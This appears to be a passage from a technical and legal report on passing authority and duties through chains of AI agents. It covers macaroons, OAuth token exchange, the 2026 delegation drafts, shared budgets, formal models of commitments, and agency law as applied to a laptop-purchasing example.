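An issuer could enforce this rule by approving every hop, but *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) shows how to enforce it without contacting the issuer. A macaroon is a credential that consists of an identifier, a list of conditions (called caveats) and a single signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string of bits. Anyone with the key can compute the string in microseconds, but it is infeasible to produce the right string without the key or to work out the key from the string.

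Suppose the firm's purchasing system issues macaroons and keeps a root key, K, that no one else knows. It first computes a signature, s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Whoever adds a condition signs it with the previous signature as the key, and passes on only the newest signature.

| Who adds the condition | Condition | New signature | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchasing system | Total at most €60,000 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition) | Nobody |
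| Purchasing system | Approved vendors only | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, condition) | A |
| A | Read prices only | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, condition) | B |
| B | Delivery quotes only | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, condition) | C |

C ends up with the identifier, the four conditions in plain text, and s₄. When C makes a request, the purchasing system recomputes the chain from K and the list that C sent. It accepts the request only if the result equals s₄ and every condition holds.

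Adding a condition takes one calculation. B had s₃, so it could compute s₄ on its own. If C wants to place an order and deletes "read prices only" from the list, the purchasing system will compute a different final signature and reject the order. To make the shorter list valid, C would need to compute HMAC(s₂, "delivery quotes only"), but C doesn't have s₂ and can't derive it from s₄. Adding a looser condition, such as "total at most €100,000", doesn't help either, because all the conditions must hold, including the €60,000 one.

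This prevents one of the failures of ordinary briefs. Even if B forgets to mention the vendor list and C never learns that it exists, the purchasing system will still refuse an order to an unlisted vendor. The protection covers only conditions that someone has added to the macaroon, so if A forwards its own macaroon unchanged, B gets all of A's authority.

Birgisson and colleagues argue that nobody can remove a condition as long as HMAC is secure, and they report that Adriana López-Alt completed security proofs for three versions of the design. The proofs also showed that the encryption used for third-party conditions must detect tampering.

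### Making a security review a condition of use

The purchasing system can check a price or a vendor's name by looking at the request. It can't tell from the request whether the security team has reviewed a file. Birgisson and colleagues handle such cases with third-party conditions, which require proof from someone else. If the firm has a file service for sending documents outside, the procedure runs as follows:

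1. The file service picks a new random key, k. It encrypts k together with the statement "this file has passed review" so that only the security team's system can read them. It also encrypts a second copy of k, using the macaroon's current signature as the key.
2. It adds both encrypted pieces to the macaroon as a condition and signs them like any other condition.
3. When C wants to send the file, it passes the first piece to the security team's system. That system decrypts the piece and checks its records. If the file has passed, it issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain of signatures starts from k. It can attach conditions of its own, such as an expiry time ten minutes away.
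4. C binds the discharge to its own macaroon, for instance by hashing the two signatures together, and submits both. The binding stops a dishonest recipient from reusing the discharge elsewhere.
5. The file service recomputes the main chain, recovers k from the second encrypted piece and uses it to verify the discharge. If the discharge is missing or wrong, the file stays where it is.

The security review is now a precondition however many times the credential is delegated, because C cannot remove it, just as it cannot remove the spending cap. A or B could also add such a condition, even one that names a reviewer the file service has no relationship with.

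The discharge proves that the security team's system approved something, but not that anyone reviewed it carefully. The statement also has to identify the exact contents of the file, or C could have one file reviewed and send another. The method only works when there is a request that can be held back, so duties that fall due after an action, such as reporting a delay, must be handled differently.

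### Checking a chain without the issuer's secret

Macaroons have a serious drawback when a chain crosses company borders. Verifying one requires the root key, and anyone who holds that key can forge macaroons with any conditions, so in practice only the issuing service can verify them. This works for orders that go through the firm's own purchasing system, but an outside vendor would have to ask the firm to verify every macaroon that C presented.

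Public-key signatures avoid this, because the key that verifies a signature can't create one. In SPKI/SDSI, an older design, certificates grant permissions from one key to another, and the verifier looks for a path of certificates from a key it trusts to the key making the request. Birgisson and colleagues note that this search can take time proportional to the cube of the number of certificates on file. Biscuit, a newer design, avoids the search by keeping the chain inside the credential, as macaroons do. A Biscuit credential is a series of blocks with public-key signatures, with conditions written in a small logic language. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, uses this language for rules such as "the tool is search or browse", "the budget is at most 50 cents" and "the chain is at most three deep".

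Public-key signatures used to be much slower than HMACs. On the server Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. Niyikiza's public-key design also lacks a useful property of macaroons. When A adds a condition to a macaroon, B never receives the earlier signature, so B can't go back to the broader version. In Niyikiza's design, B receives A's credential as part of the chain, and A's credential remains valid. The security engineer Neil Madden pointed out this difference in June 2026 on the mailing list of the group that maintains OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to accounts.

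Niyikiza replied that this was deliberate, since an orchestrator needs to keep its own permissions while it hands narrower ones to several sub-agents. B can't use A's credential because each credential names a key, and whoever uses it must prove that they hold the matching private key. The reply is sound as long as A keeps its private key to itself. Anyone who steals the key has all of A's permissions until the credential expires or is revoked.

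### What OAuth records about a chain

Most online services use OAuth instead of any of these designs. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), published as the standard RFC 8693, specifies how software can trade one credential for another at an authorisation server, the system that issues credentials. B could exchange the credential it got from A for one that suits the next service.

The new credential can allow either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from the user. Under delegation, the credential names both, with the agent's name in a field called "act", short for actor. These fields can be nested, so a credential that C presents could name the firm as the subject and C as the current actor, with B nested inside C's entry and A inside B's.

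That gives the vendor a history of the chain, but the standard by Jones and colleagues specifies that access decisions must consider only the main body of the credential and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The nested entries also contain only identities. An expiry date has no meaning inside one, and there is no place to record a €60,000 cap that applied to A.

A well-run authorisation server can still narrow the permissions at every exchange, and Jones and colleagues recommend limited scopes and short lifetimes. But they leave the policy to each deployment, so the vendor can't tell from C's credential whether the permissions were narrowed. The exchange is also a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new credential to the old one. If the firm revokes A's credential, C's keeps working unless the implementer has built a way to pass the revocation on.

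### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, engineers posted several Internet-Drafts meant to fill these gaps. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. A draft may change, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. The IETF tells readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. It lists Niyikiza's as an individual draft with no publication stream, and that draft expires on 17 December 2026.

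Some of the drafts move the enforcement into the credential. Niyikiza's draft and *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) do this, and *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related scheme. In the first two, A signs a new credential for B with its own key and includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the credential A started from. A vendor that knows only the root issuer's public key can then check the signatures and confirm that no credential is broader or lasts longer than the one before it.

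The fingerprint prevents a credential issued for one job from being attached to another. Suppose A holds one credential for the firm's laptop order and another for a server order, and both allow price searches. Without the fingerprint, B could attach its laptop credential to the server job. The permissions would look correct, but the order would have the wrong history, and cancelling the laptop job would not stop it.

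Other drafts improve the record. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds an entry for each hop, which can include the policy applied there. The authorisation server signs each entry, and if the delegator also signs it, neither can invent a delegation alone. The server can also stop and ask the user for consent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve the delegation path across exchanges, some of which disclose only part of it. Partial disclosure could suit B if B regards C's identity as a trade secret, but the firm would know less.

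Asor acknowledges that self-checking credentials are redundant when a server takes part in every hop, because the server already has the information they would prove. They are most useful when the vendor can't or won't call the firm's server each time.

### Terms that software can compare

Each new condition on a macaroon is added to a list, and the service checks every condition on the list, so it never needs to compare two conditions. In the newer drafts, the last credential in the chain has its own complete set of terms, so the verifier has to decide whether they are at least as strict as those of the credential before it.

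Numbers and lists are easy to compare. A cap of €40,000 is stricter than one of €60,000, and a list of two approved vendors is stricter than a list of five that includes both. Other pairs of conditions need more care. If A may use only Vendors 1, 2 and 3, B's credential can't allow "any vendor except 3", because that would admit vendors not on A's list. Niyikiza's rules reject this pair and any other they don't expressly allow. A verifier must refuse a request if it finds a type of condition it doesn't recognise.

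The comparison also has to stay valid when repeated. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, warns that sound hops don't guarantee a sound chain unless the relation is transitive. The subset relation is transitive, but a firm might instead treat a price limit as "no broader" if it is within 5% of the previous one. Two hops could then each pass while raising a €60,000 limit to €66,150.

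Many of the terms that matter to a principal have no such ordering. No program can reliably decide whether "a reputable courier" is stricter than "a courier with good reviews". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that whether a delegation narrows the terms depends on the domain. Whoever writes the credential has to translate the firm's wishes into lists, numbers and dates, and leave in the brief whatever can't be translated.

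Even for terms that do translate, the evidence is less complete than for macaroons. Niyikiza calls the rules for comparing conditions novel and says that formal verification is still in progress. An automated search found no counterexample among cases with up to eight conditions and eight values, which is good evidence but not a proof for larger cases.

### Actions that need no credential

All of these guarantees apply only to requests that reach an enforcement point. In the staff directory example, once C has read 20 home addresses, it can email them to a courier without presenting any credential to the firm. To prevent that, the firm would have to withhold the addresses from C or control every channel through which C can send data.

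Niyikiza lists other threats that the design doesn't cover. An enforcement point may skip the checks, or the root issuer may grant too much authority. An agent may misuse a credential it legitimately holds, since the credential doesn't control which permitted actions the agent takes, in what order or how many times. A credential closes Kanchi's gap between permitted and assigned actions only to the extent that someone has written the assignment into it.

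### Taking a credential back

A credential may need to be revoked before it expires, because the firm changes its mind or an agent loses its key. Suppose the firm cancels the purchase at 10:00. The vendor verifies credentials offline and downloads the list of revoked ones every hour, next at 10:45. If C places an order at 10:20, it will still go through, because every signature and condition is in order and the vendor's list doesn't yet include the revocation. If C's credential had lasted only five minutes, it would have expired by 10:05 at the latest.

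Asor accepts this delay in exchange for offline checking and recommends that credentials at the end of a chain last only seconds to minutes. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer that services check online each time, since networks are nearly everywhere and the extra wait is usually acceptable. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, proposes revocation that cascades through the chain in real time. Schrock makes the issuer choose in advance whether revoking a credential cancels only that credential or also blocks everything derived from it. The firm would want the second option here, since cancelling A's credential does little if C can still act.

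An online check seems the better choice for purchases, because a few hundred milliseconds matter little when the order is for €58,000. It seems less suitable for price searches, where a late revocation does almost no harm and an agent may make thousands of requests.

### One budget, two copies

Checking that each credential is no broader than the one it came from does not limit total spending, even though software can compare spending caps exactly. Suppose A splits the laptop order between two sub-agents and copies the €60,000 cap into both credentials. Each credential passes every test of attenuation because it is no broader than A's, but together they permit €120,000 of spending. If one sub-agent buys €58,000 of laptops and the other buys €59,000, the firm owes €117,000 even though neither has exceeded its cap.

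The problem gets worse as the delegation chain gets longer. If each agent copies the cap to k others at each of d levels, the agents at the bottom can together spend €60,000 × kᵈ. With two sub-agents per agent and two levels, that is €240,000. Asor notes that the format doesn't limit how many delegates one agent can have.

The proofs are correct, but they compare each credential only with its parent, while a total budget applies to all the credentials together. *AIP* states that its budget figures are ceilings for a single credential, that the verifier doesn't track cumulative spending, and that the surrounding software has to enforce the total. Without that software, even a single sub-agent could place several orders of €60,000 each.

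A could divide the budget instead of copying it, giving €35,000 to one sub-agent and €25,000 to the other. In Subramanian and Sengupta's holiday example, a coordinating agent with $5,000 gives $1,500 to an agent that books flights. The coordinator's own budget must then fall to $3,500, or the same $1,500 could be spent twice. Within one program, a programming language can guarantee this deduction. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a Rust library in which splitting a budget uses up the original and returns two new ones. The compiler rejects any code that tries to spend the original afterwards.

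No compiler can check agents that run at different companies. Schrock concludes that a signed credential alone can't enforce a shared budget, and requires every party that can spend from it to use the same ledger. The ledger sets aside the amount before each purchase and rejects the purchase if too little remains. Without such a ledger, operators may claim only that each spender has a separate limit. A third-party condition in a macaroon could serve the same purpose as the ledger by making every order depend on a fresh approval from the firm's budget system. Either way, the firm gives up offline checking, at least for spending.

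A ledger can still be wrong after a crash. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that times out, declares a worker dead and refunds its allowance to the parent. If the worker had placed a €35,000 order before the connection failed, the refund lets A spend that €35,000 twice, and the total can reach €95,000. Schrock therefore charges the budget whenever a purchase may have gone through. The firm may then be unable to spend money it still has, but it can correct that later, whereas it can't always cancel an order.

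### Whether to forbid onward delegation

A firm worried about long delegation chains may want to limit them when it issues a credential. SPKI lets an issuer mark a permission as not to be delegated, and the drafts by Niyikiza and Asor include a maximum depth that no delegate can raise. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, published in September by an industry group on digital identity, Karp (2026) argues that such limits usually make systems less secure.

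In Karp's main example, an agent has a credential that lets it read and update a database but has reached its limit on further delegation. The agent wants to run a query with a program it only partly trusts. It would be safer to give the program a read-only credential, but the limit rules out another delegation. So the agent shares its own credential, and the program can now update the database as well. Because both use the same credential, the logs no longer show which of them did what. If the system prevents sharing, the agent can still make requests on the program's behalf, which hides the program's involvement altogether.

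A depth limit also assumes that the issuer knows how its counterparties work. Karp describes a limit of three that works for everyone until one company adds a security countersignature step. Karp suggests that issuers attach a request, such as "please do not delegate", instead of blocking further delegation. Issuers would ask anyone who doesn't follow the request for a justification, and use the logs to refine the policy.

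Some limit on the length of a chain is still useful, because a verifier must check every link and an attacker could exhaust it with a very long chain. Niyikiza adds that each hop brings in another agent whose decisions the verifier has to trust. A compromised intermediate agent can't widen the permissions, but it can narrow them to suit an attacker, for instance by cutting a list of five vendors down to the one the attacker owns. Limiting both depth and the number of delegates also bounds how far a copied budget can multiply. Asor suggests a low maximum depth, such as five. Niyikiza recommends leaving some margin, because too tight a limit pushes agents to reuse broad credentials.

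Karp's argument is based on years of consulting rather than on data, and it concerns people who work around a rule to get their jobs done. Whether AI agents do the same under a depth limit would have to be tested. But part of the argument doesn't depend on how agents tend to behave, because a depth limit controls how many times a credential changes hands and can't stop B from asking C for a quote and submitting the result under B's own name. A firm that sets the limit to keep C out may only end up with no record of C's involvement.

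Karp's alternative also has a weakness in a chain of AI agents, because "Please do not delegate" is an instruction and can disappear from a brief as easily as the vendor list can. Putting the request inside a signed credential helps only if every later credential repeats it, which Niyikiza's basic checks don't require. A generous hard limit, combined with a logged request to stay within a lower one, would avoid most of both problems, provided that the verifier also checks that the request is still there.

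## Formal models of how a duty is passed on

A credential can stop C from placing an order, but it can't make C report a delay. Most of the theory about duties like reporting comes from research on multi-agent systems and access control, much of it older than language models. Researchers in those fields worked out who owes a duty after someone passes it on, and how to ensure the new holder can perform it.

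### Commitments

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a duty as C(x, y, G, p), where the debtor x owes it to the creditor y to make the condition p true. G is the group they both belong to, whose rules apply and which settles their disputes. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides, adds a trigger, so the debtor owes the result only if something else happens first. For example, B might have a duty to tell A if a delivery is delayed.

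*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes the life cycle of such a commitment. B's commitment is conditional until a delivery is late. It then becomes "detached", meaning B owes the report outright. B satisfies the commitment by telling A about the delay. Cancelling at this stage violates the commitment, while cancelling before any delay only ends it. If the laptops arrive on time, the commitment expires.

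Singh's 1999 paper allows six operations on a commitment. In this table B is the debtor and A is the creditor.

| Operation | Who can perform it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create | Usually B | B becomes the debtor and A the creditor |
| Discharge | B, by making the condition true | The commitment ends in success |
| Cancel | B, if the group's rules allow it | The commitment ends without success |
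| Release | A or the group | B no longer owes anything, and has neither succeeded nor failed |
| Delegate | The new debtor (C) or the group | C replaces B as debtor |
| Assign | A, if authorised, or the group | Someone else, such as the firm, replaces A as creditor |

If C takes over B's duty and A assigns its claim to the firm, C owes the report directly to the firm, with a single one-day limit. If each party instead copies the reporting rule to the next, three one-day limits add up.

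B can't get rid of its duty just by naming C, because only C or the group can perform the delegation. But A's consent isn't required, so A could end up with a debtor it has never heard of. In the 1999 definition, the role of debtor simply shifts, but in the 2019 slides the original debtor "remains ultimately responsible (in our work)", which gives A some protection.

Singh also requires that facts, not anyone's beliefs, determine whether the condition is met, unless the condition is itself about a belief. "B sends a report" and "the firm knows of the delay" are therefore different duties. If the report goes to an inbox that nobody reads, B has performed only the first.

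The group is the hardest part to supply when a chain spans several companies. A, B and C may have no common body that could release one of them from a duty or settle a dispute, unless a marketplace or a set of contracts provides one.

### Does the delegator stay responsible?

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, answer yes, and build the answer into their axioms. They write Tₓα for "x is responsible for action α being done", whoever does it, and SₓA for "x is responsible for the state of affairs A". Their central axiom is

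SₓTᵧα → Tₓα

If x is responsible for y's being responsible for an action, then x is also responsible for that action. This rule comes from an old legal principle, translated as "he who acts through another has acted himself".

Suppose B has told C to send the delay report, after A told B to see that someone sends it. Call the sending ρ. The logic carries responsibility back up the chain as follows:

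1. C sends the report, so T_C ρ holds.
2. C did so in carrying out B's instruction, so S_B T_C ρ holds. The axiom then gives T_B ρ.
3. B has thereby carried out A's instruction, so S_A T_B ρ holds, and the axiom gives T_A ρ.

Steps 2 and 3 require what Norman and Reed, following the philosopher Charles Hamblin, call wholehearted satisfaction. The delegate must keep to a strategy that leads to compliance, so a report sent by accident doesn't count.

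The logic is better at tracing responsibility for a duty that was performed than at assigning blame for one that was neglected. Under another axiom, SₓA → A, agents are responsible only for things that actually happen, so if C doesn't report, there is no T_C ρ to carry upwards. B is still bound by the separate commitment that A's instruction created, which C's silence leaves unfulfilled.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody ordered the harm. Norman and Reed consider a consultant who releases a psychiatric patient, who then goes home and murders his family. Under one version of their axiom, the consultant is responsible for making the killing possible, which might support a charge of negligence. A stronger version could make the consultant directly responsible for the killing itself, and they argue that many social systems should not adopt it. By the same reasoning, if A gives B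 the staff addresses and B leaks them, A is responsible for creating the risk but not directly responsible for the leak.

They also show how to forbid onward delegation. The instruction is T_B ρ ∧ ∀z ¬S_B T_z ρ, where z is any other agent. This means B must see that the report goes out and must not make anyone else responsible for it. The instruction also covers B quietly asking C for help, which a depth limit on credentials does not, but B can break the instruction.

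### Does the delegate have to accept?

In Norman and Reed's account, an instruction creates a duty if the delegator has authority over the delegate and both know it, whether or not the delegate agrees.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish weak from strict delegation. In weak delegation, one agent relies on something another will do anyway. For example, an agent might plan around a courier's public tracking page without the courier knowing that the agent exists. In strict delegation, the delegate knows that the delegator is relying on it and accepts the task. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, adds that delegation within an organisation usually passes on resources and some responsibility along with the task.

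Authority seems the natural basis for a duty when an orchestrator briefs a sub-agent in the same product, and acceptance when the two belong to different companies. Acceptance is hard to establish for software, though, because strict delegation requires a set of mutual beliefs, including that the delegate intends to do the task, and a language model's reply of "understood" is weak evidence of that intention. Singh's account does not require mutual belief. In its example, a professor who offers a student a research post is committed once the letter is mailed, before the student has read it. A logged message could establish a similar commitment between two agents.

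### One holder, and a duty to review

Work on access control is closer to what a company could install. In 2002, Schaad and Moffett analysed the delegation of obligations. In *An Extended Analysis of Delegating Obligations*, Schaad later called that analysis too simplistic because it didn't explain how a duty attaches to a person. The revised version separates general obligations, such as "clerks process orders", from specific ones, such as processing this morning's order. Many people can share a general obligation through their role, but each specific one has exactly one holder, so that it's clear who is accountable and two people don't do the same work.

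The alternative is to make a group responsible. If A tells two sub-agents that one of them should report delays, each may leave it to the other. Norman and Reed handle this by making every member responsible for ensuring that at least one of them does it. Schaad's rule looks more practical for software, because a missed report can be traced to one agent.

Schaad also requires anyone who receives a specific duty to already have the matching general obligation, so A could not pass the security review to a price-comparison agent. Delegating can also give the delegator a new duty to review the evidence that the delegate produces. In Schaad's example, Jon hands the quarterly sales report to Clara and must then check the report she writes. The review detects failures afterwards but does not enforce the original duty, and Jon could neglect the review too, since it is itself an obligation.

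Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Obligation Delegation*, add a reason to perform. Agents bid for duties that others want to hand on, and earn credits for fulfilling them in proportion to a trust rating. With the usual starting value, an agent that has fulfilled r duties and broken s has the rating

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A newcomer's rating starts at 0.5, and an agent that has fulfilled eight duties and broken two has a rating of 0.75. Chen and colleagues compare several ways of dividing blame between the delegator and the delegate. If a breach harms only the delegator's rating, the delegate has little reason to fulfil the duty. If the two share praise and blame equally, a delegator that never does anything itself can earn a good rating from other agents' work.

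In their simulations, delegation with these incentives left fewer duties unfulfilled, over both single hops and longer chains. The agents were simulated profiles, so we can't tell from this result whether language models would respond to a rating. Agents could also exploit the formula if they can easily create new identities. An agent with one duty fulfilled and three broken has a rating of 0.33, and could do better by returning under a new name.

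### A duty without the permission to perform it

None of this helps if the delegate can't act. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006), in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, observe that a system can't force anyone to perform a duty, but can refuse to assign one that its holder won't be able to perform. They describe a duty by its holder, the action, the objects involved, and a time window. The window needs an end because a duty without a deadline can never be broken.

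Irwin and colleagues call a system accountable if everyone will have the permissions they need, provided that everyone else performs their duties. Any breach can then be traced to someone's lack of diligence. The strong version requires the permission throughout the time window for a duty, and the weak version only at its end. Suppose Alice must read a file between times 10 and 20, and Bob, who owns it, must give her access between times 5 and 15. If Alice tries at 12, she may find the file closed although Bob isn't late, so the strong version fails. The weak version holds, because a diligent Bob will have given her access by time 20. Irwin and colleagues suggest that permission at some point in the window might be enough for automated agents that can keep retrying.

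Attenuation can easily violate even the weakest version. Suppose the firm takes delay reports through its own incident system, and C owes its report directly to the firm. A may read prices, place orders and post incidents. A gives B a credential that only allows reading prices, and B gives C one that only allows reading delivery quotes. Each credential is narrower than the one before it, as it should be. When a courier tells C that the laptops will be four days late, C tries to post an incident but can't, because its credential doesn't allow it.

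C has missed its duty without being at fault. B can't fix this because it has no permission to post incidents either. C could send B an ordinary message, but the firm would then depend on B and A to pass it on, which the direct report was meant to avoid.

In the notation used for credentials, let N be the set of actions that C needs for its duties and S_C the set that its credential allows. The credential must satisfy N ⊆ S_C. Since attenuation makes S_C ⊆ S_B ⊆ S_A, N must also lie inside B's and A's sets, even if neither of them ever posts an incident. Constraints set an upper limit on what a credential may allow and duties set a lower one, so a delegator that checks only the upper limit will tend to remove permissions the delegate needs.

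Timing causes a second conflict. The very short lifetimes that Asor recommends are sensible for placing an order, but a delay may emerge a week later, after C's credential has expired. The firm could avoid both problems by issuing C a separate credential that lasts until a day after delivery and allows only posting to this order's incident record, so a thief could do no worse than file false reports. If this credential doesn't derive from A's purchasing credential, it will also remain valid when the firm cancels that one.

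Performing one duty can also remove the permission needed to perform another. *On the Management of User Obligations* deals with duties that change permissions when performed. For example, if B must close C's account once the quotes are in, doing so may leave C unable to report.

Irwin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check for such conflicts in advance in every system their model can describe. Checking is fast when performing a duty never creates another duty, permissions never disappear, and the order of actions does not affect the result. An expiring credential breaks the second condition. They also give a more concrete model in which checking is fast even if permissions can disappear, but performing a duty still may not create a new one. A relay breaks that rule because C's report obliges B to report in turn, while a direct report to the firm creates no further duty. The difficulty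 of checking hardly matters for a chain of three agents, since a program could try every case, but it could matter in a marketplace with thousands.

### What a duty has to state

The duty "Report delays within a day" contains an action, a deadline and a vague trigger. An agent three delegations away would need more detail than that to carry it out.

| Item | The delay report in the laptop order |
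| --- | --- |
| Who owes it | C, with B still responsible if C fails |
| To whom | The firm, with a copy to B |
| Trigger | The courier's expected delivery date moves past the date in the order |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the courier changes the date |
| Permission needed | Posting to this order's incident record, until a day after delivery |
| Proof of performance | A time-stamped receipt from the incident system, with the courier's notice attached |
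| What follows a breach | B reports the delay as soon as it finds out, and withholds C's fee |

The security review needs less of this, because a third-party condition in the credential can hold the file back until the proof exists.

The table leaves silence from C ambiguous, but the firm could fix this by requiring a short status message every day, even when there is no delay. A missing message would then be a breach, which anyone could detect by checking the time. That is a lot of messages for a laptop order, though software can read them easily.

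### Checking C's work through B

Someone still has to compare C's reports with what happened. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four arrangements: the delegator can check the result itself, leave the check to the delegate, give it to a third agent, or skip it. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues combine the first two by having B send A signed reports, or attestations, about C's work.

For the delay report, this could work as follows. C posts the incident and sends B the receipt. B compares the time on the receipt with the time of the courier's notice and signs a statement that C reported the delay 19 hours after learning of it. A verifies the signature, finds out whether B is certified to do such checks, and reports to the firm.

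The signature proves that B made the statement, but the statement may be false. B and C may collude, or an honest B may be badly informed. If C never forwards the courier's notice, for example, B will sign a statement that there was no delay. Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as varying from task to task. Where it is high, as with a mathematical proof, software can do the checking and trust matters little. Where it is low, the delegator needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. It is easy to verify when a report was made, harder to verify that no delay occurred, and harder still to verify that C kept no copy of the addresses.

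A could ask B to attach the courier's notice instead of summarising it, or contact the courier directly about a few orders chosen at random. Both give A evidence that doesn't depend on B's judgement, though B may object to revealing its suppliers.

### Duties that the delegate misreads

All these models represent a duty as a formula or a data structure that means the same thing to everyone. A language model usually receives the duty as a sentence, which can be read in more than one way. C may interpret "delay" to mean that the goods have missed their delivery date, while the firm meant any change to the schedule. C then waits until the date has passed and reports promptly, which satisfies its own reading of the duty but not the firm's.

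The models can classify this failure, but they can't prevent it. Under Singh's rule, the facts determine whether a commitment has been violated, so C has violated its commitment whatever it believes. In Norman and Reed's logic, C has a good strategy for a different instruction. Norman and Reed deliberately leave out belief, trust and monitoring, and don't fully explore whether a delegate is competent. The guarantee from Irwin and colleagues doesn't hold here, since C had the permission and was diligent, but the firm still got no timely report. Attestation may not catch the error either, because B could read the sentence the same way as C and sign in good faith.

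Falcone and Castelfranchi come closest to the problem by describing delegates that depart from an instruction to be more helpful. In "critical help", for instance, the delegate achieves the result the delegator wanted but changes the plan. B might decide that the firm doesn't want to hear about two-hour slips and save them for a weekly summary. A competent assistant might do the same, and whether it is a service or a breach depends on why the firm asked for the reports. But the conflicts they analyse come from this willingness to help, and they explicitly set aside simple misunderstandings.

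A more exact trigger leaves less room for error. Ordinary software could compare the courier's expected date with the date in the order, without a language model and without judging what counts as a delay. But few duties reduce to comparing two dates. If the firm had asked to hear of "any serious problem with a supplier", C would have to decide what is serious, and the firm could not use any of these formal models to predict how C would decide.

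## Law, contracts and developers' rules on the receiving party's duties

Courts were interpreting instructions like "any serious problem with a supplier" long before software existed. They ask what a reasonable person in the delegate's position would have understood, and they have rules about who is liable if the delegate misunderstands. Legislators, companies and AI developers have since added statutes, contract clauses and written instructions for models. These texts are good evidence of what each party in a delegation chain must do, but they don't show whether the parties comply. For example, B could share staff data even after its operator signed a promise never to share it.

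### The companies behind the agents

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe a duty or pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), software can't give that agreement, and the penalties that discipline human agents don't discipline it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and ordered the airline to pay.

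The duties therefore fall on the companies that run the agents, which makes the legal chain shorter than the software chain. If the firm runs A itself, giving A the laptop order is much like using any other program. The first legal delegation happens when A engages B, because the firm has then engaged B's company. C's company is one step further down the legal chain.

B's company may or may not be the firm's agent in the legal sense. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, notes that economists use "agent" much more broadly than lawyers do. A legal agent represents the principal and is subject to its control, including instructions given partway through the job. A company that sells price comparisons to anyone on standard terms is probably an ordinary supplier, and owes the firm only what their contract and the general law require. A company that negotiates with vendors and places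 orders in the firm's name is probably a legal agent.

The difference matters because legal agents owe duties that nobody has to write down. They must act loyally for the principal's benefit and stay within their authority. They must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know the principal would want. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses this last duty at length. If B's company is a legal agent and learns that the laptops will be four days late, it probably has to tell the firm even if A's brief left out the reporting rule. Few of the firm's other conditions are backed by a duty like this. Legal agents must not use or share the principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's, but B could reply that it sent the addresses to C for the firm's purposes, to get the laptops delivered.

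B's company can't easily escape these duties with a disclaimer. DeMott explains that if an agreement creates the essential structure of agency, a clause denying any fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty) doesn't remove that duty. The parties can still narrow what the duty covers. Auction houses, for example, act as legal agents for sellers, but their contracts let them consult outside experts on a work even when the seller objects. B's company could similarly reserve the right to choose its own subcontractors.

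### Legal subagents

The traditional rule is that a delegate may not delegate, since the principal chose this delegate and not someone else. California turned the rule and its exceptions into a statute. Under section 2349 of the California Civil Code, an agent may pass on its powers in four cases, unless the principal has specifically forbidden it:

- The act is purely mechanical.
- The agent can't lawfully do it but the sub-agent can.
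- Delegating such powers is the local custom.
- The principal has specifically authorised the delegation.

Collecting shipping quotes might count as mechanical, but deciding which courier should receive 20 home addresses would be harder to call mechanical. The exception for custom could become more important as companies get used to agents that call other agents, although no statute written for human agents specifies how common the practice must be to count as custom.

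The Restatement replaces the list with a general test. An agent may appoint a legal subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Actual authority can be implied, and it depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. The choice was probably within the assistant's authority, since the instruction stressed urgency and didn't mention cost. By the same test, an instruction to "find the best delivered price" probably allows B's company to ask others for shipping quotes, but an instruction that no staff data may leave the firm would rule out giving them the addresses.

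Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. If the appointment is valid, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also the principal's agent. In Irish law, by contrast, a subagent who has no contract with the principal generally owes its duties to the agent who hired it, according to Legal Guide's *Liability and Delegation*.

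| Relationship | Restatement, section 3.15 | Irish law, if the firm has no contract with C's company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's company to the firm | Its own duties, plus responsibility for the conduct of C's company | Its own duties, plus possible liability for the defaults of C's company |
| C's company to B's company | The duties of an agent | The duties of an agent or contractor |
| C's company to the firm | The duties of an agent | Generally none directly |

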